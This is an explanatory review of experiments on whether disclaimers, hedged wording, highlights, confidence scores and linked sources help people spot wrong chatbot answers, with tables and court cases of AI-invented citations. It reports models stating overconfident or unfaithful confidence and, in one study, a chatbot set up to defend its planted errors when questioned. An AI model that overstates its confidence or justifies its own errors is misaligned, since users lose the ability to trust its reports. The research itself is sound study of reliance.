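A warning that makes users less likely to accept both true and false answers can still be worthwhile if a good flag selects which answers carry it. In the earlier invented example, the blunt notice made staff ten percentage points less likely to accept false answers and eight points less likely to accept true ones. If it appeared with all 1,000 answers, staff would accept 10 fewer false answers and 72 fewer true ones. If it appeared only with the 170 flagged answers and staff reacted in the same way, they would accept 8 fewer false answers and about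 7 fewer true ones.

Flags become less useful as errors become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are false, the same detector flags 8 of them along with 99 true answers, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. That could lead to alarm fatigue.

### Expressions of doubt in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested warnings written into the answer itself. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer, and let them use any resources, including the web. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

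For some participants, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For others, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
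| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with answers that expressed no doubt, first-person doubt changed all four measures significantly, while impersonal doubt changed none of them significantly. Neither kind changed participants' general beliefs about the system's ability and integrity. People who worked without AI did best, which is unsurprising because half the AI's answers were wrong.

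Kim and colleagues placed the expressions of doubt at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Like the random flag in the table, the hedges couldn't have helped anyone find the wrong answers. They could still have raised accuracy by making people more doubtful of a system that was wrong half the time, or by prompting them to look for answers elsewhere.

An exploratory breakdown measures the loss in correct answers. The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly had either accepted a right answer from the AI or rejected a wrong one.

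| | Right answers accepted: unhedged | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers accepted: unhedged | Wrong answers accepted: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 88.5% | – | 67.0% | – |
| First-person doubt | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0. By the break-even rule, it is worthwhile when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. An impersonal hedge cut acceptance by 15.2 and 11.7 points, so its threshold is about 43%. If a chatbot were wrong 10% of the time, hedges placed at random would fall short of both thresholds. The good flag in the worked example would exceed both, because 47% of the answers it marks are false. These thresholds are rough, since each group that saw hedges had fewer than 100 people.

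First-person doubt also seems to have made people more cautious about answers that carried no hedge. People who saw it accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the other two groups. They may have thought the doubt was about the system itself. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of this group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. But people who saw first-person doubt did not accept fewer right answers than the group that saw no doubt, so they were not distrusting every answer.

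### Highlighting doubtful figures

Highlights can mark the particular words or numbers that need checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested them in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025) with people choosing between cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On the last of the five comparisons, the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because it used the figure for when the back seats are up. Of the people using the model, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

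In the second experiment, 120 participants used a tool built on GPT-3. For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For another, it also highlighted the remaining measurements in green. A third group saw plain text. On the one comparison where the model's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the two easier comparisons was high in all three groups.

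People who saw highlights did better mostly because they asked follow-up questions. Of those who began the hard comparison by asking the tool to compare the cars directly, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without them. On the easier comparison just before it, 5 of 24 people with highlights asked one, so they evidently checked more when the comparison was harder.

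The experiment's design favoured highlights. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the hard comparison, so the red highlights mostly marked real errors, and anyone who asked again got the correct measurements. Outside the experiment, a model may repeat its mistake. The main result also comes from a single pair of cars.

Highlighting worked less well in Bo and colleagues' trial, where people also became less likely to follow correct advice. A low probability may be a better sign of error for a measurement than for a word, since a model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit. Spatharioti and colleagues describe a programming study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that supports this distinction. Highlighting code that programmers would probably need to edit worked better than highlighting code the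 model had given a low probability.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A model's wording often gives little indication of how likely its answer is to be right, even when its internal probabilities are informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's judgments of their accuracy. Each participant judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, seeing the question and the model's explanation but not its confidence. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

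Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

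An AUC of 0.78 corresponds to the weak flag in the table. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a detector with that AUC that flags 10% of true answers would also flag about 43% of false ones. The figure may differ for everyday questions because the researchers chose questions spread evenly across the models' confidence levels.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each increase in stated certainty raised their confidence in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflected its internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. Ratings in this subset were closer to the models' accuracy than ratings of ordinary explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better.

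The matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions correctly, though, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. Across these experiments they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier trial. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers were right among those with similar scores.

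*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found no benefit from showing users a model's uncertainty, in a trial using difficult medical questions. Participants who saw only the model's answers were right 65.7% of the time, and those who also saw one of three uncertainty displays were right 61.7% to 64.8% of the time. The differences were not significant. At least one participant checked answers carefully on the web, felt very confident and still got half the questions wrong.

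These trials may understate the value of knowing that an answer is doubtful, because participants had to settle on an answer. A person who sees that a drug dose is uncertain can ask a pharmacist or wait.

Small differences in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". A developer who wants a phrase to convey that an answer has a 70% chance of being right therefore has to test how readers interpret it.

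Percentages are ambiguous too. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some took a score to be the chance that the answer was correct, some the proportion of the answer that was accurate, and some how much of it came from the cited source. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot, and these effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator accompanied them.

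### More credit for answers without a flag

When some items carry a warning, people tend to believe the others more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that this can be rational, because fact-checkers may have examined a headline without a tag and found it true. Likewise, in the worked example, an answer without a flag has a 2.4% chance of being false instead of 10%.

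People trust unflagged answers too much when they overestimate how many false answers the checkers catch. If 10% of answers were false, and a detector flagged 20% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, about 9% of the unflagged answers would be false. A reader who believed the detector caught 80% of false answers would think only 2.4% of the unflagged answers were false.

In two studies, Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect of attaching warnings to false headlines. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In the second, 1,568 people chose which headlines they would share, and three-quarters of the false ones carried a red "FALSE" stamp.

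| Headline | Accuracy rating (0–1): no tags in use | Accuracy rating (0–1): tags in use | Would share: no tags in use | Would share: tags in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, tagged | 0.220 | 0.187 | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, untagged | 0.220 | 0.229 | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, untagged | 0.530 | 0.542 | 40.9% | 44.5% |

In the first study, belief in untagged headlines rose by about a third as much as belief in tagged ones fell. In the second, sharing of untagged false headlines rose by nearly half as much as sharing of tagged ones fell. If these effects stayed the same size whatever the number of tags, fact-checkers would have to tag about a quarter of false headlines before tags reduced overall belief in them, and about a third before tags reduced sharing. Tags also made true headlines more credible, which is a benefit.

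In the second study, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE". This eliminated the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it, because people could now see that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. A chatbot could similarly mark the claims that a program had checked against a source, but the mark would have to mean what readers think it means. The green highlights in the car experiment meant only that the model had given a number a probability above 50%. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer.

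*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a tool that estimates uncertainty for individual passages, also warns that users are likely to assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. It advises designers to avoid giving that impression.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's own hedges produce the effect. In Kim and colleagues' trial, people who saw impersonal hedges accepted unhedged wrong answers about as often as people who saw no hedges, while people who saw first-person hedges accepted them less often. Readers may not take "I'm not sure" to mean that the answer was checked, so they have less reason to conclude that the other answers passed a check.

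### Flags that are wrong

A mistaken flag can make people disbelieve something true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, a second could choose whether to see it, a third saw fact-checks written by people, and a control group saw only the headlines. Half of the participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would share it.

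ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers about 13. Participants who had to see these fact-checks became 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false. They also became 9.12 percentage points more likely to believe the false headlines about which it gave uncertain answers.

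Overall, discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, a change that could be due to chance. It rose by 18 points among those who saw fact-checks written by humans, mainly because they believed more of the true headlines.

ChatGPT's verdicts were informative, however. Someone who rejected every headline it called false and accepted all the others would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. The participants didn't use the verdicts this way, perhaps because "unsure" is a poor label for a group of headlines that were mostly true. Cabrera and colleagues' participants similarly made little use of information that an AI was usually wrong about certain reviews. A flag therefore needs to be easy to interpret as well as accurate.

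The trial also had a far higher share of false headlines than a real news feed. If 1% of headlines were false and ChatGPT made errors at the same rates, then for every 1,000 headlines it would label 9 false ones and 198 true ones as false, so about 96% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. That estimate depends on only 20 true headlines, four of which ChatGPT got wrong.

DeVerna acknowledged in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that this version of ChatGPT is out of date and that participants saw only one response from it. A current model with web search would probably recognise many more true headlines. People might still believe its mistaken verdicts, perhaps more readily if it were usually right.

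### How well current models signal doubt

Models rarely warn of their own errors unless prompted. Even Anthropic's models, which hedged the most in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, hedged in only 39% of their wrong answers. This is in effect a hit rate, and it is lower than the weak flag's 43%. The false alarm rate is unknown.

Models do better when asked to state their confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for its answer and the probability that it was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01. Someone who guessed among four options and always reported 25% confidence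 would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, at 0.367. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation. The small models matter because companies often choose them for cheap or fast chatbots. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

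A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a useful flag. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09, better than any model in the test, but its reported confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors. It also reviews evidence that self-reported confidence tends to be too high and changes with the wording of the request. To judge a flag, a developer needs its hit rate and false alarm rate on the questions that users ask.

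Confidence ratings from very small models can be almost useless as warnings. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

Models may already contain the information needed for better warnings about particular answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the activity so that stated confidence followed the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error in every model tested. This requires access to a model's internals, so a company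 that rents a model would depend on the developer to do it.

Another common method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. *SpanUQ* documents that this fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Many of the errors in Kelly and colleagues' test came from questions that a model failed every time. If the wrong answer was also the same each time, this method would not flag it, and readers who trust unflagged text more would be especially likely to believe it.

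## Whether doubt leads to checking

A warning can make a reader doubt an answer, but it doesn't supply the right one. A voter who doubts a polling date still has to look it up. If she doesn't, she can only guess whether to believe it.

For a warning to lead someone to reject a false answer for good reason, she has to notice the warning, doubt the answer, try to check it, find the error and act on what she has found. People can drop out at any step. In an invented example, 100 people see a false answer with a disclaimer below it. Sixty notice the disclaimer, half of those doubt the answer, 40% of the doubters check it and half of the checkers find the error, so six people learn that the answer is false. If a more striking notice made all 100 people doubt the answer, but the same proportions checked it and found the error, 40 would check and 20 would learn that the answer is false. The other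 80 still wouldn't know.

Some of those 80 might reject the answer anyway. They would be right this time, but their blanket distrust would lead them to reject a true answer too. Doubt without a check therefore mostly shifts response bias, while a successful check improves sensitivity.

### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues group these steps under three headings. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing the answer with another source, and they distinguish trying to check from succeeding. Reliance is whether the answer affects the person's decision. A person may see that an answer needs checking and use it anyway, or reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it.

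Readers can doubt an answer because a figure looks implausible or conflicts with what they know. They can also doubt it because they know that answers of that kind, such as citations or policy details, are often wrong. A fluent hallucination may give them no reason for the first sort of doubt, so the second could be valuable. But no study in the review compared riskier and safer content in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people check the riskier kind more.

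Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, ten examine only the last step, reliance. Six others examine both reliance and verification, and two examine both reliance and scepticism. When a disclaimer has no effect in one of the ten, the results can't show whether people overlooked it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They cite the trial with medical students and the economics experiments, in which trust in AI fell but agreement with the article did not fall significantly.

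Blanchard and colleagues summarise the law-test trial by Bo and colleagues too negatively, however. They write that its three interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and treat the trial as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But the disclaimer did change behaviour, improving the appropriate reliance ratio on the law questions, although that gain rests on few answers. The trial is also poor evidence about awareness, since their own table lists it as a study of reliance alone.

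### The cost of checking

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people check and whether checking helps. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional model called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to run their own searches.

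People who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had sources but left them closed. At one extra minute per answer and the 5.1% error rate measured on election questions, someone who checked every answer would spend about 20 extra minutes for each false answer they encountered. If half the checks missed the error, they would spend about 40 minutes for each one they caught, so skipping most checks is often reasonable.

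An answer that looks complete also gives people less reason to look further. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. When it added an explanation, that fell to 28%, and participants became more confident in their own final answer.

Advertising may weaken doubt before anyone sees a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the disclaimer also markets the chatbot, sometimes as reliable or already vetted. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay, which had claimed without evidence that its chatbot was the equivalent of a human lawyer. Blanchard and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because they saw it as magical. These people may therefore be less inclined to look for errors, as well as less able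 to spot them.

### People who always check and people who never do

For many people, checking appears to be a habit. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button next to the answer to open a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

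Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites, meaning pages other than chatbots and AI summaries, for all six questions, and 63 visited none. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions.

Participants were poor judges of when to be careful. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Those who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer.

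Yazan and colleagues didn't test a warning, but their results suggest how many people one could influence. People who checked every answer don't need a warning, and a line of small print seems unlikely to sway those who never checked, because they ignored the search button in front of them. That leaves the 54 who checked some answers and not others. The proportions may differ in ordinary use, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the tracking extension.

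### Putting the evidence within reach

Links to sources can make checking easier, but most people don't open them. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and 45 opened one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues found that links supplied by their chatbot accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited, and most of those who checked used other sources.

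People look at evidence more often when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims with help from an AI system that gave a verdict, a certainty score and, for some participants, an explanation. Participants could click to open two documents containing the evidence within the page. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people clicked on external links 10–28% of the time.

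The comparison overstates the effect of convenience, because the task was fact-checking and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe has less reason to open a document. People again seemed to use explanations as a substitute for checking. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

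Even with the documents at hand, participants chose to use the AI's verdict in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong and 73.4% of the cases where it was right. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.99, so participants could partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The experiment had no group without the documents, so it can't show how much of that ability came from reading them.

An answer's wording might also prompt users to check it. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot with only six participants, who checked citations 70% of the time when an answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't.

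### What sources do to people's answers

The Theta experiment also shows how sources affected people's answers. The table gives the share of replies participants agreed with, and the d′ and c calculated from those shares.

| What came with the reply | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
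| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong replies more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong reply usually seemed more plausible.

Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any reply, right or wrong. Sources made people better at telling right replies from wrong ones and hardly changed their overall tendency to accept replies. Based on these figures, adding sources would be worthwhile at any error rate, because people accepted fewer wrong replies and no fewer right ones. The increase in accepted right replies wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong replies was.

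Opening a source often didn't lead people to the correct answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any and 19.5% for people who had no links. Participants chose whether to open links, so the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% may also reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't.

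People could catch some errors without an outside source, because three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong replies with such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the difference could also come from the three questions involved.

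### Search results beside the answer

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find errors when they have search results. The experiment used the same three kinds of answer as the team's earlier trial of a warning tag. Each of 560 Americans rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

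| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered ratings of hallucinations by 0.24 to 0.38 points, somewhat more than the warning tag did, without lowering ratings of true answers. Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the group with no search results did. Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the two sets of results, and suspect that people discount evidence supplied by the system that wrote the answer.

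About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. Even so, both groups that had results rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale. A reader who finds a page that broadly agrees with an answer may not notice that one figure differs.

Both groups with search results rated the model lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason not to make checking too easy.

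Searching helps less when online sources conflict. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. The researchers had written most of the questions so that search results would conflict. One asked which country has the most forest per person. Some sources list French Guiana, but it is a French territory, so the correct answer at the time was Suriname. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were not more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more. The difference in accuracy may therefore come from the people rather than the tools.

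### Asking the chatbot again

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask the same chatbot whether it is right. Kim and colleagues tried this in a smaller study before the Theta experiment. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, first using it as they liked and then repeating the questions with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. In seven of the 11 cases where someone reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, that person had checked a source.

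In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people behave when they accept a model's errors. Seventy-seven people used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. They logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, grouped similar sequences of these actions by computer, and compared the groups with the number of errors that ended up in each person's work.

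On the trip task, heavy relyers pasted text five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. Light relyers pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. On the ranking task, heavy relyers went back to the chatbot for each item, while light relyers read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.

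Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then accepted its answer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation followed by trust. If they are right, these people doubted the answer but took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error. It was set up to justify its planted errors when questioned, so asking again could hardly have helped. The pattern came from only nine people, and a pause could as easily mean distraction as doubt. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't show that making people paste less would make them catch more errors.

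### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designers try to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, not a language model, suggested a replacement and was right on three-quarters of the questions. In one design, people decided first and could then revise their choice. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

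When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw the suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time. Across the three designs, that fell to 48%. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people who worked without the AI, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

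Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the designs and 56% without. Since the designs helped when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. By the break-even rule, the designs would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough, but most chatbots are wrong less often than that on most subjects.

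Deciding first also works only for people who can form a view of their own, as the participants could by looking at the plate.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers over citations fabricated by an AI system. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all her files after she cited cases invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not be held in contempt over false citations.

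An invented case is one of the easiest hallucinations to expose, because a lawyer only has to look it up, and lawyers have a professional duty to check. So when lawyers file invented cases, the difficulty of finding the error doesn't explain it. Either they didn't doubt the citations, or they doubted them and didn't look them up.

By 14 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database contained 1,434 court cases from around the world involving material invented by AI. Blanchard and colleagues take records like this to suggest that awareness and general warnings may not be enough where checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip. The count shows that invented material keeps reaching the courts, but not that warnings fail, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The rate would be about one in 700 if there were a million such filings, or one in 14 if there were 20,000.

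A rising count wouldn't show whether warnings work either. Suppose that one year AI puts invented citations into 10,000 draft filings and lawyers fail to catch them in 5%, producing 500 cases. A few years later, AI use has quadrupled, so 40,000 drafts contain invented citations, but warnings have halved the failure rate to 2.5%. Cases would double to 1,000 even though the warnings had worked. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers look harder for fake citations, and it leaves out every draft in which a warned lawyer looked up an invented case and deleted it.

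A law firm could get closer to an answer by recording how many invented citations its staff remove before filing, then auditing a sample of filings for those they missed. If the firm warned only some of its offices, comparing the share caught in warned and unwarned offices would show whether the warning led people to check.
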